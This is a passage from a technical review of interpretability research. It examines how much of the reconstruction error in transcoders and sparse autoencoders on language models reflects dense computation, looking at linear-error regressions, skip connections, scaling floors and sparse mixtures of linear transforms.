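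If over half of what a transcoder does in late layers is copy strong neurons, then the part of those layers' work that transcoders capture must be fairly concentrated. We can't infer much about the rest, because sparse dictionaries tend to drop small contributions.

The transcoder also copies some neurons that top-k selection would miss. On a typical token at layer 22, the neuron matching the strongest latent has a median rank of 12 among all neurons, and the neuron matching the 32nd strongest has a median rank of about 250. This may be partly because top-k selection ranks neurons only by their activation and ignores the length of their output vectors. A replacement model with 64 neurons per layer therefore leaves out some individual contributions that a transcoder with 64 latents keeps.

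### Sparse or diffuse combinations?

The remaining latents, which match no single neuron, are more relevant to dense computation. Each could combine a few neurons or hundreds, or be an accident of training.

Shabalin and Piotrowski present evidence for accidents. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, then looked for latents that appeared in both. With 32,000 latents and 64 active, about 9,800 recurred, of which 7,600 were neuron features. Latents that were not neuron features also tended to stay close to where they started. Their read directions had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their initial values, compared with nearly zero for neuron features.

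However, these results are weaker for JumpReLU transcoders. In one with 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recurred across random starts, but only 13,000 were neuron features, so more than 50,000 recurred without resembling any single neuron. Most of the latents that fired also rotated well away from their initial directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they cannot explain this recurring group. These latents could represent combinations of neurons that the model really uses.

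They examined a few such combinations. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three layer-22 neurons respond, none of which is specific to red. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "teddy". One of their transcoders has two latents that seem to represent only "red". The sum of four neurons has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to one latent's write direction and 0.78 to the other's, which accounts for 72% and 61% of their squared lengths.

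A broader test measured how often the neurons closest to a latent are among the 128 most active when that latent fires. In a standard transcoder with 32 active latents, the closest neuron was in this group 64% of the time, and at least one of the next three closest was in it 77% of the time. Chance would be around 1% for a single neuron. Many latents thus appear to refine the activity of a few strong neurons. But the closest neuron is missing from the group about a third of the time, even though the group is twice as large as the one pruning usually retains.

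The table also includes a transcoder whose latents each depend on a parent neuron. Each pair of neuron and sign has 16 latents, which can fire only if the neuron is among the 64 most active. This restriction raises FVU by just 0.026 compared with the standard transcoder, so strong neurons contain most of the information needed to decide when latents should fire. Weak neurons may still contribute a lot to the output, because a latent that fires with its parent can write a direction that includes contributions from weaker neurons.

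It is unclear whether any latents represent diffuse combinations of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski think unaligned features probably involve many neurons firing together, but they analyze only small sets of neurons because larger ones are too hard to interpret by inspection. They also mention informal observations that low activations can be as interpretable as high ones, or more so. If this holds up, it would be a mistake to dismiss small activations as noise.

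Addition in Llama 3.1 8B shows how easy it is to underestimate weak contributors. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that are important for addition. Zeroing them reduces accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found 87 latents in a public transcoder that write to the same small subspace. 63 of them closely match the addition neurons' write directions, and the other 24 match them moderately.

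Removing the contributions of the 24 moderate matches alone had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of incomplete training. But removing the 63 close matches left accuracy at 75.2%, and removing all 87 lowered it to 30.6%, a further drop of about 45 percentage points. Accuracy may simply fall steeply after a certain amount of damage, since subtracting the contributions of the 63 close matches twice reduced it to 43.7%. Either way, a group of weak contributions can seem unimportant when tested alone and still matter in combination with others.

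### How the layer responds to small changes

The evidence that an MLP layer's work is widely spread is stronger for its Jacobian than for its output. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the layer's full Jacobian with those of a transcoder and of the most active neurons, using the same number of units for both. They flattened each matrix into a vector and measured the cosine similarity.

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian has a similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. Neuron features alone reach the same similarity, while all the other latents together reach only about 0.05. In the late layers of the 4B, 12B and 27B Gemma 3 models, the most active neurons outperform transcoders by 0.1 to 0.2 without any training.

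These similarities are low. The squared cosine is the share of the Jacobian's squared norm that an approximation can explain after optimal rescaling. That share is about 9% for the transcoder and would be 16% to 25% for neurons with a similarity of 0.4 to 0.5.

Choosing better units wouldn't improve the match much. Shabalin and Piotrowski also calculated the best match that any matrix could achieve with a rank equal to the number of active latents, and report that the strongest neurons achieve most of it. Much of the layer's response to input changes must therefore lie outside its 50 or so strongest directions. For example, if the best rank-47 matrix had a similarity of 0.5, that would be the same similarity as for a layer that responded equally strongly in about 190 directions. A real layer probably has a few strong directions and many weak ones.

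This limits any transcoder with a few dozen active latents, but the model may not use all of the missing response. The comparison gives equal weight to every input direction, including those along which activations barely vary in practice. It also counts neurons that contribute nothing to the current output. The Jacobian describes only very small changes, whereas researchers usually test a circuit by switching a feature off or amplifying it several-fold.

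### A control without dense computation

To know how much transcoder error to attribute to dense computation, we need to know how much error would remain without dense computation. The main model in *Sparse Transformer*, a five-layer network trained on simple children's stories, has no such computation in its MLP layers because only eight neurons are active in each. A transcoder with 8,192 units, as many as the layer has, and the same limit of eight active units could in principle reproduce the layer perfectly.

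In practice, the transcoder for the middle layer has a normalised error of 0.94%. None of this error can come from dense computation, so it must come from imperfect training. Allowing 16 active latents, twice as many as the layer uses, reduces the error only to 0.68%. An SAE trained on the same output has an error of 3.6%, even though it too could represent the true decomposition.

The training method also affects the error. A Matryoshka transcoder, which is trained to produce usable reconstructions from smaller parts of its dictionary as well as from the whole, has an error of 3.6% with eight active latents. That is nearly four times the error of the standard version, although both approximate the same computation. Two dictionaries can therefore differ greatly in unexplained variance for reasons unrelated to the model.

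Low error doesn't guarantee that the dictionary has found the right parts, either. The standard transcoder explains about 99% of the output, but the average cosine similarity between the neurons' true output vectors and their closest matches in the dictionary is only 0.71, and for their input directions it is 0.56. These averages weight rare and common neurons equally, so the transcoder may have learned the common ones well and the rare ones poorly.

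The same model shows that good predictions on this kind of text don't require dense MLP computation. With eight of 8,192 neurons active in each layer, it matches the validation loss of a dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer. A curve fitted to the study's 35 models suggests that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight raises the loss by about as much as making the layer 2.3 times wider would lower it. But the sparse model was trained under this restriction from the start, and training without it does not particularly discourage small contributions.

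The standard Gemma transcoder with 64 active latents leaves about 18 times as much error as the transcoder in this control. Dense computation could explain some of the difference, but so could the greater difficulty of fitting a much larger model trained on far more varied text. A closer control would need an exactly sparse model similar to Gemma in size and training data.

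## How much of the dictionary error can be predicted linearly from the input?

The error's relationship to the input offers some clues about where the error comes from, which we can't learn from its size. Engels and colleagues found that, for SAEs on the residual stream, a linear map from the activation predicts between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the dictionary. The nearest equivalent for an MLP layer is a transcoder with a linear map alongside its latents, and this extra map also reduces the error considerably.

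### The two regressions

Engels and colleagues used public SAEs from Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and from Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each model on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large text dataset, and discarded the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their regressions on 150,000 and tested them on the other 97,000.

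One regression predicts the squared size of the error, a single number per token:

‖x − SAE(x)‖² ≈ a·x + a₀

The other predicts the whole error vector:

x − SAE(x) ≈ B·x + b₀

Here a is a vector and B is a square matrix, both chosen to minimise the squared prediction error. R² is the share of the variance that the prediction explains on the test tokens, so 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means one no better than always guessing the average. For the error vector, Engels and colleagues average R² over the vector's dimensions.

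R² for the error's squared size is between 70% and 95%, highest in the middle layers and lower in the first few and last few. R² for the error vector ranges from 15% to 72%. Engels and colleagues summarize these ranges in their abstract as "over 90%" of the error's norm and "about half" of the error vector, which hides a lot of variation. Wider dictionaries have less predictable errors on both measures. A higher L0 makes the error vector less predictable but its size generally more predictable.

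Overfitting is unlikely to explain much of this. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so there are about 40 training tokens for every coefficient in a row of B. A regression on pure noise would also score about zero on the test tokens. But the training tokens were sampled at random, so tokens from the same passage ended up in both the training and test sets. Splitting the data by passage would have been a stricter test.

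The prediction B·x is called the linear error, and the rest of the error vector is the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues also measure how much of the activation's variance remains unexplained after adding the linear error to the reconstruction:

nonlinear FVU = 1 − R²(x, SAE(x) + B·x)

If a dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and B predicts half of the error, the nonlinear FVU is about 15%. In the middle layers, the nonlinear FVU stays roughly constant as dictionaries get wider at a fixed L0.

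### What a linear map can recover

Suppose the residual stream activation x contains a feature of strength w along a direction y, perpendicular to everything else, and the dictionary has no latent for it. The error is w·y. Since w is the component of x along y, a linear map can compute this error exactly, so R² = 1.

Now suppose the dictionary has a latent for the feature, but the latent has a threshold. The strength w varies uniformly between 0 and 1. The latent reconstructs it perfectly above 0.5 and is off below 0.5, so the error equals w for weak activations and zero for strong ones. The variance of w is 1/12, the variance of the error is 5/192, and their covariance is −1/48. Therefore

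R² = (1/48)² / (1/12 × 5/192) = 0.2

The best-fitting line slopes downwards because the dictionary only makes errors when the feature is weak. The 80% of the error that this line doesn't predict counts as nonlinear, even though the feature is a linear function of x. The nonlinearity comes entirely from the latent's threshold.

In a fully trained SAE, some linear predictability is guaranteed. Once the latents' activations are fixed, finding the best decoder is a linear regression, and least squares leaves an error that is uncorrelated with the variables it uses. The error is therefore uncorrelated with the reconstruction. (The latent in the last example breaks this rule, since training would adjust its scale and the decoder's bias.) Let x_d be the activation's component along some direction and e the error's component. Since x_d is the reconstruction plus e, the covariance of e and x_d equals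 the variance of e, and

R² = Var(e)² / (Var(e)·Var(x_d)) = Var(e) / Var(x_d)

This is the FVU along that direction, which is 1 where the dictionary reconstructs nothing and 0.1 where it captures 90% of the variance. The regression uses all of x, so it does at least this well.

Over the whole space, R² is then roughly an average of these FVUs, weighted by how much of the error lies in each direction. If R² is one half, the error typically lies in directions where the dictionary loses about half of the variance. If the dictionary's overall FVU is much lower than that, the error must be concentrated in directions that it reconstructs unusually badly. Engels and colleagues similarly suggest that the SAE mostly fails to learn some large linear subspaces.

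We can't tell from this what is in those subspaces, because the rule depends only on variances and covariances. Suppose one dictionary misses 10,000 rare features and another misses 10,000 tiny contributions present on every token. If the missing directions have the same distribution in both cases, the two errors have the same covariances and the same R². Linearly predictable error is therefore as consistent with missing rare features as with dense computation.

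A low R² doesn't rule out dense linear content either. In the earlier example with 20 large contributions and 2,000 small ones that follow a bell curve, all the error comes from the small contributions, and R² is the share of their variance that the TopK dictionary drops.

| Active latents (L0) | Share of the small contributions' variance dropped (R²) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 88% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 500 | 29% |

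R² falls as L0 rises, as Engels and colleagues found, even though the activation contains only a linear sum. At L0 = 500, over 70% of the error would count as nonlinear, only because the dictionary now keeps the larger values and drops the rest.

### Overlapping features

The regression is easy when the directions are perpendicular. Engels and colleagues also tried it on artificial activations, each a sum of about 100 directions from a set of 100,000 random ones in 4,000 dimensions. They simulated a dictionary by deleting some of the directions from the sum. Since they added no noise and left the remaining features intact, we might expect only linear error.

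Instead, the reconstruction and the linear error together left some variance unexplained, most of all when an intermediate number of features was missing. This follows from the rule above. If the missing features account for a share q of the variance in every direction, then R² = q and the nonlinear FVU is q(1 − q), which peaks at 25% when half of the variance is missing. A linear map can't separate missing features from learned ones when both fill the same space, so nonlinear error can also consist of ordinary features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet.

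Engels and colleagues had more success with artificial activations based on real latents. They took an SAE's reconstruction x′ = SAE(x), whose features they knew exactly, and passed it through the same SAE again with some latents masked. They added random noise to x′ to imitate a dense component, and added noise to the SAE's output to imitate errors introduced by the dictionary.

This time the test worked as intended. The estimated dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise in x′, and the estimated introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise in the output. The cross-correlations were only 0.14 and 0.10. Engels and colleagues therefore hypothesise that linear error is mostly unlearned features and dense content, while nonlinear error is mostly mistakes the dictionary introduces.

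I would be cautious about this result if it were the only support for the hypothesis. The features in x′ are ones that an SAE has already separated, so they may overlap less than the features it has missed. The noise added to the output is also independent of x′, so no linear map could predict it, whereas real introduced error depends on the input, and part of it may well be linear.

### What the size of the error shows

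The squared size of the error is a different kind of quantity, and its predictability does say something about sparse features. Engels and colleagues give the argument for perpendicular features that are either off or on at a fixed strength s_i. If w_i is the feature's current strength, then w_i² = s_i·w_i in both states. The squared size of the sum is therefore

Σ w_i² = Σ s_i·w_i

The right-hand side is linear in x, so a regression can predict it perfectly. The argument holds approximately when the directions overlap slightly and few features are active together.

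If a dense contribution is equally likely to be positive or negative, its square is uncorrelated with the contribution itself, because +c and −c have the same square. If contributions like this caused most of the variation in the size of the error, the regression should fail. An R² of 70–95% suggests that something closer to on/off features causes most of the variation.

But R² only measures how much of the variation between tokens is predicted. Suppose the error always contains 2,000 perpendicular contributions of size 0.1 with random signs, and sometimes also a missing feature of size 3. The squared size of the error is 20 without the feature and 29 with it. A linear map can predict this squared size perfectly if the feature is perpendicular to everything else, yet the dense contributions make up most of the error on every token. So "over 90% of its norm" doesn't mean that 90% of the error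 consists of sparse features.

Simpler variables don't explain the result. For Gemma 2 9B SAEs with 131,000 latents, Engels and colleagues tried to predict the size of the error from the token's identity, the number of active latents, the size of the activation and the model's loss. All predicted it considerably worse than the full activation did, except that token identity did better in the first few layers.

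### Shrinkage

The linear map B does more than undo uniform shrinkage. If an SAE had the right features but made every reconstruction 10% too small, the error would be 0.1·x, and a linear map would predict it perfectly. The linear error would then point in the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity of 1. Engels and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.5.

Directions missing from the dictionary could easily produce a cosine similarity of 0.5 between the linear error and x. If the linear error were exactly the part of x in a subspace that the dictionary missed, the similarity would be the square root of that subspace's share of x's squared length, so a share of 25% would give 0.5.

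The 10% smaller norm of Gemma Scope's reconstructions doesn't necessarily indicate shrinkage either. If a reconstruction omits a component that is perpendicular to the rest of the activation and accounts for 19% of its squared norm, the reconstruction's norm is √0.81, or 0.9 times the original, even if everything else is reproduced exactly. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, tested for shrinkage more directly by calculating the single factor that would best rescale each SAE's output. For both Gemma Scope and their own SAEs at layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models, this factor was close to 1, so there was little overall shrinkage.

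### Do linear and nonlinear error differ in kind?

Engels and colleagues applied the size regression to five vectors for each of 329 SAEs: the activation, its reconstruction, the full error, and the linear and nonlinear errors. The regression predicted the activation's squared size almost perfectly. It predicted the squared size of the nonlinear error notably less well than that of the linear error, which they take as evidence that nonlinear error isn't a sparse sum of linear features.

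However, the comparison favours the linear error, because B·x can inherit the sparse structure of x, including features already in the dictionary. If x is a sum of features with directions y_i, then B·x is a sum of the same features with directions B·y_i. A useful control would be to apply an unrelated matrix to x and see whether the result passes the test just as easily.

They also trained separate new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE, which had about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60. The two parts were roughly equal in size. After about 100 million tokens, the SAE trained on linear error had an FVU of about 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the one trained on nonlinear error.

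As a test of interpretability, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each of 1,000 random latents per SAE, then predicted from the explanation where the latent would be active. Latents from the linear error scored about five percentage points higher across all levels of activation.

These differences are consistent but small for two kinds of error that might be fundamentally different. Both SAEs also did badly, which may be the more striking result. If linear error came mainly from a modest number of missed features, a second dictionary should have found them and explained most of the variance, but it left over half unexplained. The missing features could be too numerous or too rare for the new SAE to learn, or much of the linear error could be dense.

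### Better encoders and earlier layers

Part of the error could come from the encoder choosing the wrong latents or activations, even when the dictionary contains the right directions. An SAE's encoder chooses them in a single step. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind proposed replacing the encoder with inference-time optimisation, which keeps the trained write directions and searches for good activations for each input. His algorithm, gradient pursuit, adds latents one at a time based on how well they match the remaining error, and readjusts the active ones as it goes. On a one-layer model, gradient pursuit preserved the model's performance significantly better than the original encoders at the same L0.

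Engels and colleagues applied gradient pursuit to the layer-20 Gemma 2 9B SAEs with an L0 near 60, allowing as many active latents on each token as the original encoder used. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but nonlinear FVU hardly changed. They suggest that gradient pursuit mainly fixes easy linear errors such as shrinkage.

So a poor encoder probably isn't the main source of nonlinear error. The sparsity limit could still be a source, because in the bell-curve example the encoder is already the best possible one and the nonlinear error remains.

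Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from earlier parts of the model. They used reconstructions from separate Gemma Scope SAEs for the previous residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. Each reconstruction predicted between 6% and 10% of the total error and between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error.

The layer-20 SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50% of its nonlinear error, but this figure is misleading, as the paper points out. The reconstruction equals x minus the linear and nonlinear errors, so a regression on it can recover some of the nonlinear error whatever its cause. The 4–14% predicted from earlier components is more informative, and it leaves most of the nonlinear error unexplained.

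### Specialised dictionaries

O'Neill and colleagues repeated both regressions on SAEs trained only on medical text, about 195,000 question-and-answer examples (roughly 50 million tokens), mostly from medical exams. At the same L0, these SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the size and direction of their errors were both harder to predict linearly than those of Gemma Scope's SAEs, across different widths and sparsity levels. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear.

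We would expect a lower R² from any dictionary with a lower FVU, so it isn't independent evidence that the remaining error is of a different kind. Reconstruction also improved, and many of the new latents represent specific medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis, whereas the example medical latents from Gemma Scope include ones for "often" and "a" or "an". This suggests that some of a general dictionary's linear error consists of features it could learn if they were more common in its training data. But exam questions are also narrow and repetitive, which may make them easier to reconstruct.

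Researchers repeating these regressions on newer dictionaries should check whether a single direction dominates the variance. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the most variable direction increased the median FVU by only 2–5%, so the results of Engels and colleagues probably don't depend on that direction. For Gemma Scope 2, the newer set for Gemma 3, leaving it out about doubled the FVU.

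### Adding a linear channel

If part of the error is linearly predictable from the input, an obvious remedy is to add a linear channel to the dictionary. For an SAE, this channel has to be narrow. An SAE reconstructs its own input x, so an unrestricted linear map could copy x perfectly and make the latents unnecessary.

Delisle and Tan tested the narrowest version, with one dimension. They removed the most variable direction from the residual stream, trained a TopK SAE on the rest, and added the removed part back to the output. Error outside that direction fell in every model, by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B but by only 0.8–4.9% in the others. Most of the gain remained when they gave the SAE one fewer active latent to offset the extra number needed to record the removed part.

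When a token had an extremely large activation in Qwen, GPT-2 or Pythia 1.4B, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents for the dominant direction. A linear channel can therefore free many latents for other uses. But one dimension accounts for little of the error in most of these models, so any dense linear component must occupy more than one dimension.

An MLP layer allows a much wider channel, because its output is not simply a copy of its input. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a full linear map to a TopK transcoder:

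TC_skip(x) = W_dec·TopK(W_enc·x + b_enc) + W_skip·x + b_dec

W_skip is trained together with the latents. In Pythia 160M, it has about 0.6 million parameters, compared with about 50 million for a transcoder with 32,768 latents. With W_skip, the transcoder's Jacobian is W_skip plus the usual sum over active latents, which relaxes the limit on the Jacobian's rank. But W_skip is the same for every token, so the part of the Jacobian that changes between tokens still has a rank no higher than the number of active latents.

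Paulo and colleagues compare transcoders for Pythia 160M with and without the skip connection. The table shows their variance-explained figures as FVU, and how much the model's loss increases when the transcoder replaces the MLP layer.

| Layer | FVU without skip | FVU with skip | Loss increase without skip | Loss increase with skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 19.3% | 14.7% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
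| 4 | 25.7% | 12.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 22.2% | 13.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 14.8% | 9.7% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 15.6% | 11.2% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

From layer 2 onwards, the skip connection removes between 24% and 51% of the error. This is a rough upper limit on how much of the plain transcoder's error was linear in the layer's input. A linear map added to a finished transcoder could remove only the linear part, whereas joint training can also use the freed latents for something else. The limit assumes that both versions trained equally well, which isn't certain because, in one comparison, a plain transcoder with 64 active latents increased the loss more than one with 32, although it should have been at least as accurate.

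The skip connection didn't make the latents harder to interpret. With 32 active latents in Pythia 160M, the average score on one automated test rose from 78.7% to 80.9%, and on another from 85.4% to 86.4%. But these scores cover only the latents. W_skip is a dense matrix that nobody has explained, so some of the lower error comes from moving part of the layer's computation out of the dictionary and into that matrix.

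The evidence from larger models is less direct, because Paulo and colleagues compare skip transcoders only with SAEs trained on the MLP output. The skip transcoder increased loss by 0.53% in Gemma 2 2B and 1.00% in Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 1.60% and 1.50% for the SAE. Without a plain transcoder in the comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the linear map. Google nevertheless adopted skip transcoders for Gemma 3, and its *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* cites the idea that MLP layers behave partly linearly.

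A skip connection doesn't always improve predictions as well as reconstruction, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found with their pruned neurons.

The linear part of a transcoder's error is more informative about the layer than the linear part of an SAE's error. An SAE's input is also its target, so some of its error is almost automatically linear in the input. When a transcoder's error has a linear part, some of the MLP layer's computation is close to a linear function. Thousands of neurons with nearly constant gates could produce such a function, which would be a simple form of dense low-magnitude computation.

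A few dozen large input features could also explain the skip connection's success. If an MLP layer responds linearly to 60 features in its input, a plain transcoder may need 60 active latents to represent the response, while W_skip can represent it without any. The skip connection's success therefore shows that limiting the number of active latents increases the error, but not that the contributions W_skip recovers are small. Analysing W_skip could at least show how many dimensions these contributions occupy. Paulo and colleagues suggest decomposing it into its main directions, but leave this to future work.

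Even with a skip connection, the transcoders leave 10–15% of the variance unexplained from layer 2 onwards in Pythia 160M, and 18–33% at the four layers reported for Gemma 2 2B. Dense contributions that are linear in the layer's input can't explain much of this remainder, since W_skip could have learned them. Any dense computation in the remainder would have to be nonlinear in the input, and rare features and ordinary training error would contribute to it too.

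## What happens to the error as the dictionary grows?

As a dictionary gets wider, it should capture more of the rare features, gradually removing them from the error, while dense contributions should remain. For SAEs on the residual stream, the error shrinks with width but seems to level off well above zero.

### A power law with a constant

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and GPT-4, with up to 16 million latents for GPT-4. In a pure power law, each doubling of the number of latents multiplies the error by the same factor, so the error eventually approaches zero. Adding a constant made the fit substantially better. For a GPT-4 layer five sixths of the way through the model, their formula for n latents, k of them active, amounts to

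FVU = A·n^(−α) + B

where A = exp(−0.50 + 0.26·ln k), α = 0.017 + 0.042·ln k and B = exp(−1.32 − 0.085·ln k). The constant B is the floor, the error that would remain however wide the dictionary became.

| Active latents (k) | FVU at 33,000 latents | FVU at 16.8 million latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

With 32 active latents, the floor would make up two thirds of the error at the largest width.

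Gao and colleagues had expected no floor, because a large enough dictionary can give every activation its own latent. The constant can therefore only describe a limited range of widths. Their tentative explanation is that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the error shrinks more slowly in the less structured ones. When they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise, the extreme case of unstructured data, the exponent α was only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of similar dimension. Halving the error requires a dictionary 14 times wider at an exponent of 0.26, but more than 30 million times wider at 0.04.

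Engels and colleagues took this to mean that activations may have components with denser structure than ordinary SAE features, and studied the error for that reason. Gao and colleagues mention only other kinds of structure and unstructured noise, neither of which has to be computation that the model uses.

The way the floor depends on k is compatible with many small contributions, though noise would behave the same way. Doubling k lowers the floor by about 6%. In the earlier example with 2,000 small contributions, going from 50 to 100 active latents lowers the error by about 3% if the contributions are all the same size and by 14% if they follow a bell curve.

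### Why a fitted floor is weak evidence

Suppose an SAE with 16,000 latents has an FVU of 0.28, made up of a floor of 0.12 and a remainder of 0.16 that halves each time the dictionary gets 16 times wider. Its FVU then falls to 0.20 and 0.16 over the next two steps. Now take a curve with no floor, where m is the width relative to the smallest dictionary:

FVU = 0.183·m^(−0.04) + 0.097·m^(−0.35)

| Latents | With a floor of 0.12 | Without a floor |
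|---|---|---|
| 16 thousand | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 262 thousand | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 million | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 67 million | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 billion | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The two curves agree to two decimal places until the dictionary has about a billion latents. A researcher with only the first three measurements could easily fit a floor of 0.12 to an error that actually goes to zero. The fit can establish only that some of the error shrinks much more slowly than the rest over the widths tested.

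Incomplete training can also flatten the curve. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4, so a dictionary 1,000 times wider needs about 90 times as many tokens. They trained the 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens and still ran out of compute before it converged. If wider dictionaries fall further short of convergence, the curve flattens even when a dictionary could learn everything in the activations.

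Many sets of SAEs don't cover enough widths to test for a floor. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They could estimate a floor at only six layers, because most layers had only two widths in common. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports power laws with no constant term, and with exponents between 0.12 and 0.18, for SAEs trained on vectors that each summarise the abstract of a scientific paper. This result doesn't contradict the GPT-4 fit, because these vectors are a different kind of data from a residual stream.

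### Linear error shrinks and nonlinear error stays

Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts is more informative than total FVU. Engels and colleagues did this for Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths with similar L0. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the linear error shrank as the dictionaries widened, while the nonlinear error stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's variance. At the other four layers they examined, two in each model, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, but these layers had too few SAEs to be sure. A higher L0 reduced the nonlinear error.

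Engels and colleagues also fitted a power law plus a constant to the total error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The fitted constant is larger than the nonlinear error, which implies that some linear error would remain even in an extremely wide dictionary. They suggest that the difference estimates the dense part of the activation, because such a dictionary would have learned all the sparse features, and they assume that the errors it introduces are nonlinear.

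This is one of the few attempts to quantify dense content, but the estimate relies on extrapolating the floor. If the total error kept falling slowly, as on the second curve above, the gap could consist of rare features that even the widest dictionary had not learned. The estimate would also be too large if some of the introduced error were linear.

If the nonlinear error came from missing features that fill the same space as learned ones, it would fall as the dictionary grows instead of staying constant. It would follow the earlier q(1 − q) rule, where q is the total FVU. For total FVUs of 0.28, 0.20 and 0.16, the rule gives nonlinear errors of about 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13, a drop of a third.

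In the bell-curve example, where the dictionary drops small contributions below a threshold, widening the dictionary doesn't change the error because it already has all the directions it needs. But as the number of active latents increases from 50 to 100, the nonlinear error in the example rises from 5% to 9% of the total variance, whereas Engels and colleagues found that it falls.

Their own hypothesis, that the dictionary introduces most of the nonlinear error, better fits the constant level of that error. About 60 latents are active at every width, so their total error need not change as the dictionary grows. To explain why the error falls as L0 rises, we also have to assume that additional active latents correct some of the others' errors. This is plausible because training adjusts all the latents together, but nobody has tested it directly.

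### Large and small SAEs fail on the same tokens

Engels and colleagues also compared errors token by token. For every pair of SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with L0 near 60, they multiplied the smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a single number to predict the larger one's. The predictions were accurate overall, though less so when the two widths were further apart. A large SAE therefore usually has high error on the same tokens as a small one. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank with width, while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same size on each token.

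Rare features alone would also make the small and large SAEs' errors correlate, even though one might expect a larger dictionary to fix some tokens completely and leave others unchanged. Suppose the small SAE's error consists entirely of missing features that are equally strong and occur independently, and the large SAE has learned some of them. If a share r of the error remains, a token with M missing features in the small SAE has r·M on average in the large one, and R² is exactly r. Going from an FVU of 0.28 to 0.20 would therefore give an R² of 71% with no dense content.

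Differences in how hard tokens are to reconstruct would raise R² further. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens in a passage are harder to reconstruct, and suggested that the residual stream holds more features there. Engels and colleagues ignored the first 200 tokens of each passage, which should reduce this effect, but a technical sentence may still involve more features than a simple one. A sentence with twice as many features will tend to have twice as many missing from a dictionary of any width.

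Dense contributions could explain the correlation only if the amount of dense content depended on the text. If 2,000 small contributions are present on every token, their total squared size hardly varies, so they can't make the error consistently larger on some tokens than on others. Per-token errors would be better evidence if researchers compared R² with the share of error remaining and controlled for how many latents are active on each token.

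### Transcoders and sparse mixtures of linear transforms

The evidence on scaling is thinner for transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues compared them with MOLTs on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A MOLT approximates the MLP layer's output as

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t·x − b_t)·U_t·V_t·x

Here U_t·V_t is the matrix that unit t applies to the input, e_t is the direction it reads, b_t is its threshold and φ is an activation function. Training penalises active units in proportion to the size of their matrices, so most units stay off.

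To limit the number of parameters, Lindsey and colleagues give each matrix a low rank. For every unit of rank 512 there are two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32. They found that this mixture works better than giving every unit the same rank. Mixture of Decoders, a similar method by Oldfield and colleagues, allows full-rank matrices but makes them share parameters.

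Lindsey and colleagues increased training compute 1,024-fold, with 32 times as many parameters and 32 times as many training steps. The largest transcoders had about 10 million latents, so the smallest would have had about 300,000. At a given L0, the transcoders' error appeared to level off towards the top of this range, but the MOLTs' error did not.

They caution that poor tuning could explain the flattening. Too few training steps seems a less likely cause, since the number of steps grew in proportion to the number of latents, faster than Gao and colleagues needed for their SAEs. The learning rate is another possibility. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which an SAE still converges scales as 1/√n. If transcoders behave similarly, this limit would be nearly six times lower for the largest transcoders than for the smallest.

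MOLTs have lower error than transcoders with the same number of parameters, which suggests that the flattening, if it is real, comes from how transcoders represent the layer. An MLP layer's output is a fixed function of its input, so it has no random part that a replacement could not learn. Noise in the input can pass through to the output, but a replacement can still learn how the layer transforms it.

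Lindsey and colleagues think it would probably take an astronomical number of latents to cover everything a model does if each were as specific as those for single additions. They add that a concept too rare to get its own SAE latent might result from applying a fairly common transform to a fairly common feature. A MOLT could then produce the concept without a separate unit. This would explain some of Olah's rare features without dense computation, although a matrix of rank 512 could equally reproduce the sum of hundreds of small contributions.

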